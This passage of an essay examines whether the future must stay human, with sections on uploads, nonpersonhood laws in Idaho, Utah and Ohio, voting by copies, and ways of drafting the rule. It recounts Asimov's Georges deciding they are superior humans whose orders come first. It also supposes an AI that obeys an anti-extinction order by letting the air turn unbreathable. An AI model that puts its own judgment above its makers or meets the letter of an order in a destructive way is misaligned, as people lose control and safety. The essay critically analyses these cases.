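| The future must stay human | That better lives can make up for the end of humanity | Yes |

There are still a few things to regret. For example, someone who loved the sound of human voices in a choir may reasonably be sad that nobody will hear it again, without calling the whole story a catastrophe. Only someone who holds the axiom's continuity form has to say that this gentle, happy history ended in catastrophe.

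Even then, the verdict depends on what "human" means. Under Finneron-Burns's definition, which requires human bodies, humanity has ended, while under Greaves's no extinction of the kind that matters has occurred. To pass Hoel's Shakespeare Test, a civilisation need only still reflect Shakespeare and be able to appreciate him. If the artificial children enjoy *Twelfth Night*, their civilisation passes, so Hoel would need a stricter test to condemn the handover.

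A defender of the axiom might appeal to the horror that many people feel at the story, but it is hard to know what they are reacting to. Someone who reads that the artificial children are conscious may still picture machines that only act as if they were, or may suspect that the couples were under pressure after all. The horror would then come from ordinary doubts about consciousness or consent.

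Suppose archaeologists discovered that humans had themselves replaced an older intelligent species, which raised the first humans, grew fond of them and slowly stopped having young of its own. We would probably feel grateful, and somewhat sad that we never met them, but few of us would think that the world had gone wrong when it passed to us. If the older species had held its own version of the axiom, it would have had to see our existence as part of a catastrophe. Both judgements make sense as expressions of loyalty, but they can't both be true as claims about value.

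Someone who holds the axiom could also defend it as a precaution. In practice, nobody will be able to guarantee that the successors are conscious or that everyone is choosing freely, and people who profit from AI will be tempted to believe both too soon. A firm rule that the future must stay human would protect us from that temptation. This argument is sensible, but it justifies the rule by the risk of fraud and error, so the rule is no longer an axiom. The rule would also lose this justification if the risk became small enough.

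People don't need the axiom to refuse the handover either. A couple who want a human daughter can have one. They don't wrong an artificial child by not creating it, and even Shiller would let them choose. They need the axiom only to say that their neighbours, who freely raised a happy artificial son, helped cause a catastrophe.

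## Rules, laws and machine instructions that use the word "human"

Philosophers can leave the verdict on a peaceful handover open, but a legislature that puts the word "human" into a statute, or an engineer who puts it into a machine's instructions, will eventually need to know whether some particular being is human. Isaac Asimov's stories explored this problem in machines long before anyone could build such a machine. His First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The law doesn't define "human being", so each robot has to get a definition from its makers or work one out.

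### Asimov's robots choose a definition

In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a manufacturer wants to sell robots on Earth, where many orders will come from foolish or untrustworthy people. Its robots must obey every human order, so the director of research builds a series nicknamed George, which he hopes will learn whose orders deserve obedience. Two of the Georges agree that an educated, principled and rational person should take priority over an ignorant and immoral one, and that skin colour and physical disability are irrelevant. The Georges are among the most educated, principled and rational individuals on the planet, and they differ from ordinary people only physically. They conclude that they are human beings of a superior kind, and that their own orders come first.

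Much of this reasoning is defensible, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky also held that what a mind is made of makes no difference to its moral status. The Georges go wrong by using a test of whose judgement to trust as a test of who is human. We trust a ship's captain over the passengers in a storm, but we don't conclude that the passengers are less human. Nobody had told the Georges which test to use for which question, and the answer they reached put them in charge.

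The settlers on Asimov's planet Solaria give their robots no such freedom. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Solarian robots count as human only those who speak with a Solarian accent, a test that would admit a good mimic and exclude a Solarian who had lost her voice. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set thousands of years later, the Solarians have redesigned their own bodies and brains, and their guard robots recognise nobody else as human. That definition is consistent and decisive, covers the people who hold it, and tracks what they care about, which is themselves. A definition can therefore pass all four tests and still permit murder, because the tests measure only how well it serves the people who use it. Here the victims could include visitors who belong to *Homo sapiens* far more clearly than the Solarians do.

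Even a good definition of "human" does little to protect people if the machine applying it is wrong about the facts. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a detective realises that a warship with a robot brain and no crew might assume that other ships have no crews either. It could then kill many people without knowingly breaking the First Law. Uploads would make such mistakes more likely, because a building full of running uploads would look like any other data centre. A machine with orders to protect them would have to find out what the computers were running before cutting the power.

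Some of Asimov's robots also adopt a higher law, which forbids them to harm humanity or to let it come to harm. This law is close to the continuity form of the axiom, written as an instruction. One of these robots admits that the robots could never decide how to apply it, because humanity, unlike a human being, is an abstraction.

### Survival as the easier thing to agree on

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, made almost the opposite judgement. They examined how 29 directions for AI research might each help to prevent human extinction. They chose extinction over the wider class of global catastrophes because it is relatively concrete and most people agree that it matters. "Beneficial AI" would have been a harder target because people's preferences are ill-defined, changeable and conflicting, so researchers would first have to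 settle what it means to benefit humanity.

Critch and Krueger admit that even the meaning of "survival" is open to some dispute. Hans Moravec imagined people replacing themselves with digital emulations, and Robin Hanson imagined an economy in which modified emulations do most of the work. Critch and Krueger set aside the question of whether humanity would be extinct if such emulations kept running after the last biological human died. They suspect the answer makes little difference to most present-day work on preventing extinction, though it could become important later.

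For most of their agenda this seems right. A method for safely shutting down an AI, or for seeing how it reaches its decisions, is useful whoever counts as human. But one of their arguments depends on the answer. They argue that most possible future states of the Earth would kill us, so an AI powerful enough to transform the planet would probably wipe us out unless people had made an effort to keep it safe. Uploads need electricity and working computers but no breathable air, so they could survive many conditions that we couldn't. If a world of uploads counts as humanity's survival, an AI with orders to prevent extinction could obey them by scanning everyone and letting the air become unbreathable. Whoever writes those orders therefore has to decide whether uploads count as human, even if researchers can leave the question open while they choose what to study.

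### How three laws would classify an upload

American state legislators have begun to write laws that say who is not a legal person. Legal personhood is the capacity to have legal rights and duties, such as owning property or being liable for damage. Companies have it, so it isn't the same as being human, and most of the sponsors are mainly worried about liability. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) quotes one who thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer and fears that companies will blame a car crash on their software. Other sponsors have something closer to the axiom in mind. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that the sponsor of Utah's law told a committee that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it".

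Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. Its sponsor's original version denied personhood to "animals", which include humans. Within a week she had changed this to "nonhuman animals" and added a clause to protect corporations, which Liebman notes are arguably inanimate objects. The final text, the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars any court, legislature or rule-making agency in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood in anything on a longer list, which also includes weather. It defines a "human being" as a member of *Homo sapiens*. Neither text defines artificial intelligence.

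The Ohio General Assembly's proposed *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces its outputs by computation. The sponsor, Thad Claggett, told WVXU that the bill is less about marriage to chatbots, which it would ban, than about keeping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions (*AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills*, 2026).

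The Idaho and Utah laws remain in force. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), but a judge dismissed the case that May without ruling on those arguments. Ohio's bill is still in committee. Claggett, who chairs the committee, said in November 2026 that none of its eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. The legislators have until mid-December to act. Similar proposals keep appearing, most recently in Kentucky, as *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September.

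None of the drafters seems to have had uploads or edited humans in mind. The table shows whether each text, read literally, would deny personhood to either.

| Being | Idaho | Utah | Ohio (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's upload | Probably, as AI or an inanimate object | Probably, for the same reasons | Yes, as AI |
| The man with a replaced brain | Probably not | No, if he still belongs to *Homo sapiens* | Unclear |
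| The gene-edited descendant, if she belongs to a new species | Yes, as a nonhuman animal | Yes, as a nonhuman animal | No |
| An ordinary company | No | No | No |

Only Ohio's definition clearly covers the upload, which is software, reproduces human thinking and works by computation. Ruth's lawyer could object that the upload really thinks rather than *simulates* thinking, just as a simulated computer really computes. That argument would also exempt any other artificial mind that really thought, so a court would probably reject it as contrary to the bill's purpose. The upload then couldn't stay married or own anything. Whoever ran it, perhaps the clinic, would own its earnings and have to pay for any harm it did. The man with the replaced brain is a harder case. He is presumably a natural person, but the electronics in his skull fit the definition of an AI system, and under the bill no AI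 system is a person.

Under the Ohio bill, AI systems are also "nonsentient entities for all purposes". A legislature can decide who may own a house, but not whether an upload feels pain. The clause would only give courts a reason to ignore evidence of that pain. Claggett doesn't need the clause to hold companies responsible, because legal personhood and feeling are independent. Companies are legal persons even though they feel nothing, and dogs have feelings without being legal persons. Liebman points out that Idaho and Utah deny animals personhood but still prohibit cruelty to them.

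In those two states Ruth's lawyer would have more arguments. A copied brain isn't obviously *artificial* intelligence, since nobody designed the way it thinks, and a mind that asks where its husband is may not be inanimate. Idaho's law only forbids anyone to *grant* personhood. If the upload is Ruth, she was already a person before the scan, so nobody has to grant her personhood. Utah's law rules out that argument by also forbidding officials to *recognise* personhood. Its final catch-all clause covers only members of a "taxonomic domain", the broadest group into which biologists sort living things. That clause doesn't cover an upload, because an upload isn't an organism.

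If the interbreeding account of a species is correct and the gene-edited descendant could not have children with people like us, a literal reading of Utah's law classes her as a nonhuman animal, though all her ancestors were people. The upload, which has no body, would have a better legal argument for personhood than she would. A judge would surely look for a way to avoid this result, perhaps by choosing an account of species on which she is human.

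### If every copy has a vote

Suppose instead that a country counts every upload as human and gives every adult human a vote. It has 150 million voters. A politician uploads herself and doubles the number of her copies every day. After 28 days she has 2²⁸ copies, or about 268 million, and can outvote everyone else. A rival who doubles his copies every two days has only 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by then, so whoever copies fastest wins. Copying is already a problem for theories of personal identity, but the country can't put off its election until philosophers agree on one. Liebman mentions a similar danger from artificial minds that companies or governments might produce by the billion.

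Dearnaley's main remedy is to make all copies of a person share one vote, so the politician would gain nothing by copying herself. In *3. Uploading*, he leaves open how copies who disagree should divide the vote. Under this rule, an enemy could also steal her scan and run a million copies of it, which would reduce her own share to about a millionth of a vote. The country could refuse to count copies she hadn't agreed to, but then a million adults who had done nothing wrong would have no vote.

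Dearnaley wants copies to share their human rights and moral worth in the same way, which is much harder to accept. Copies can reasonably divide a vote, because it is a share in a joint decision, but if a thousand copies of Ruth are in pain, each hurts as much as she would alone. Under his rule, their pain together would count for no more than one person's, so hurting one of them would matter a thousand times less than hurting Ruth's neighbour.

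His second remedy addresses the other advantages of uploads, which could think faster than we do, merge with their own copies and upgrade themselves. Dearnaley would either forbid most of these things or attach conditions to them, such as the loss of mental privacy, close supervision by an AI, or changes that made the upload care more about others. Some of these conditions resemble the checks pilots accept in order to be licensed to do something dangerous, but changing somebody's motives goes much further. Dearnaley himself warns that uploads will resent being second-class citizens.

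To enforce these rules, he proposes a legal system run by an AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload. He accepts that engineers would first have to learn how to make such an AI reliably serve people's interests. Even a reliable AI would face the same problem of definition as Asimov's Georges, though it would have far more power than they did. It would have to identify which minds were copies of whom and decide what to do about those, like Mina, who were copied from nobody.

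A commenter on Dearnaley's essay objected that no country has ever let every human vote. Dearnaley replied that societies have become more equal as technology has made it easier for resentful people to do serious damage. The commenter answered that somebody could simply switch off troublesome uploads, or copy them less often. If so, uploads might need legal protection because they couldn't rely on their power to cause trouble. Seventeen-year-olds and foreigners are human and still can't vote in most national elections, so a country could also count uploads as fully human and limit their votes for a separate reason. It could, for example, make a new copy wait eighteen years to vote, as a baby does. By then, the politician's copies might no longer agree with her.

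Another possibility is not to make such minds. Liebman reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that could produce conscious AI. Metzinger is concerned about the suffering of such minds, but a ban wide enough to include uploads would also protect elections, though it would mean that Ruth could not be uploaded and would die.

### Ways of drafting the rule

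A drafter could set a line between humans and non-humans, as legislatures do with voting ages, but would still have to choose where to put it. Drafters can rely less on the word "human" in at least three ways.

#### Naming the people

A machine's instructions could list everyone alive on a given date and require the machine to keep them safe and respect their choices about their own lives. The man whose brain is replaced over a thousand operations would stay on the list throughout. Ruth could state before her scan that her upload should take her place, and the machine could follow her wishes without deciding whether she had survived. The clause Idaho added for corporations similarly protects the kinds of organisation that state law already recognised before July 2022.

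Such a list excludes everyone born later. The drafter could add the children of those on the list, but would then have to say whether "children" includes edited descendants, artificial sons and whole towns of simulated people, so the problem of definition returns. If the drafter adds nobody and nobody uploads, everyone on the list will be dead in little more than a century. Someone who holds the continuity form of the axiom could hardly accept that. Respecting people's choices is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a persuasive enough machine could talk them into choosing whatever was easiest to provide.

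#### Using several definitions

Lawyers often define a word for one purpose only. Utah's definition of "human being" applies only within its chapter on legal personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes another Utah provision that expressly includes "an unborn child at any stage of its development". The legal theorist Visa Kurki, whose work Liebman discusses, argues that legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties with no exact border. A small child, for example, has a right to life but can't sign a contract.

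For uploads, a ban on cruelty could protect anything that can suffer. An owner could leave her property to anyone she named, including her upload. Voting could follow Dearnaley's rule, and a treaty against extinction could count only living human bodies. The public might support some of these rules. Liebman cites a study in which people were more willing to let robots have energy and updates than votes or property. Even a Utah senator who opposed personhood for the Great Salt Lake suggested that the legislature could give the lake a right to "be functional".

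With separate definitions, the axiom can no longer be called a single principle. Once the cruelty rule depends on suffering and the voting rule on fairness between voters, only the treaty still needs the word "human". Separate definitions also make abuse easier. An upload might count as Ruth for claiming her house but not for paying her mortgage, so legislators would have to make sure that her debts went with her property.

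#### Deciding later

The drafter could instead write the rule for clear cases, as Critch and Krueger did with their research agenda, and say who will decide the rest and what happens in the meantime. The temporary rule should favour actions that people can reverse. For instance, technicians might be allowed to pause an upload but not to delete it, and new copies might have to wait for the vote. In Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a robot who wants to be human seeks recognition for most of two centuries before human lawmakers grant it. That is slow, but safer than letting a robot decide for itself that it is human, as the Georges did.

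This leaves people without an answer when they need one. Ohio's committee first heard House Bill 469 in October 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, and had not voted on it more than a year later, even though today's chatbots are a much easier case than Ruth. A pause might not harm the upload, but Ruth's husband would keep getting older.

The drafter also has to say who will take part in the later decision. If only biological humans may vote, the uploads will have no say in their own standing. If the uploads may vote too, the temporary rule treats them as members of the community before their membership has been decided, and the side with the most copies may win.
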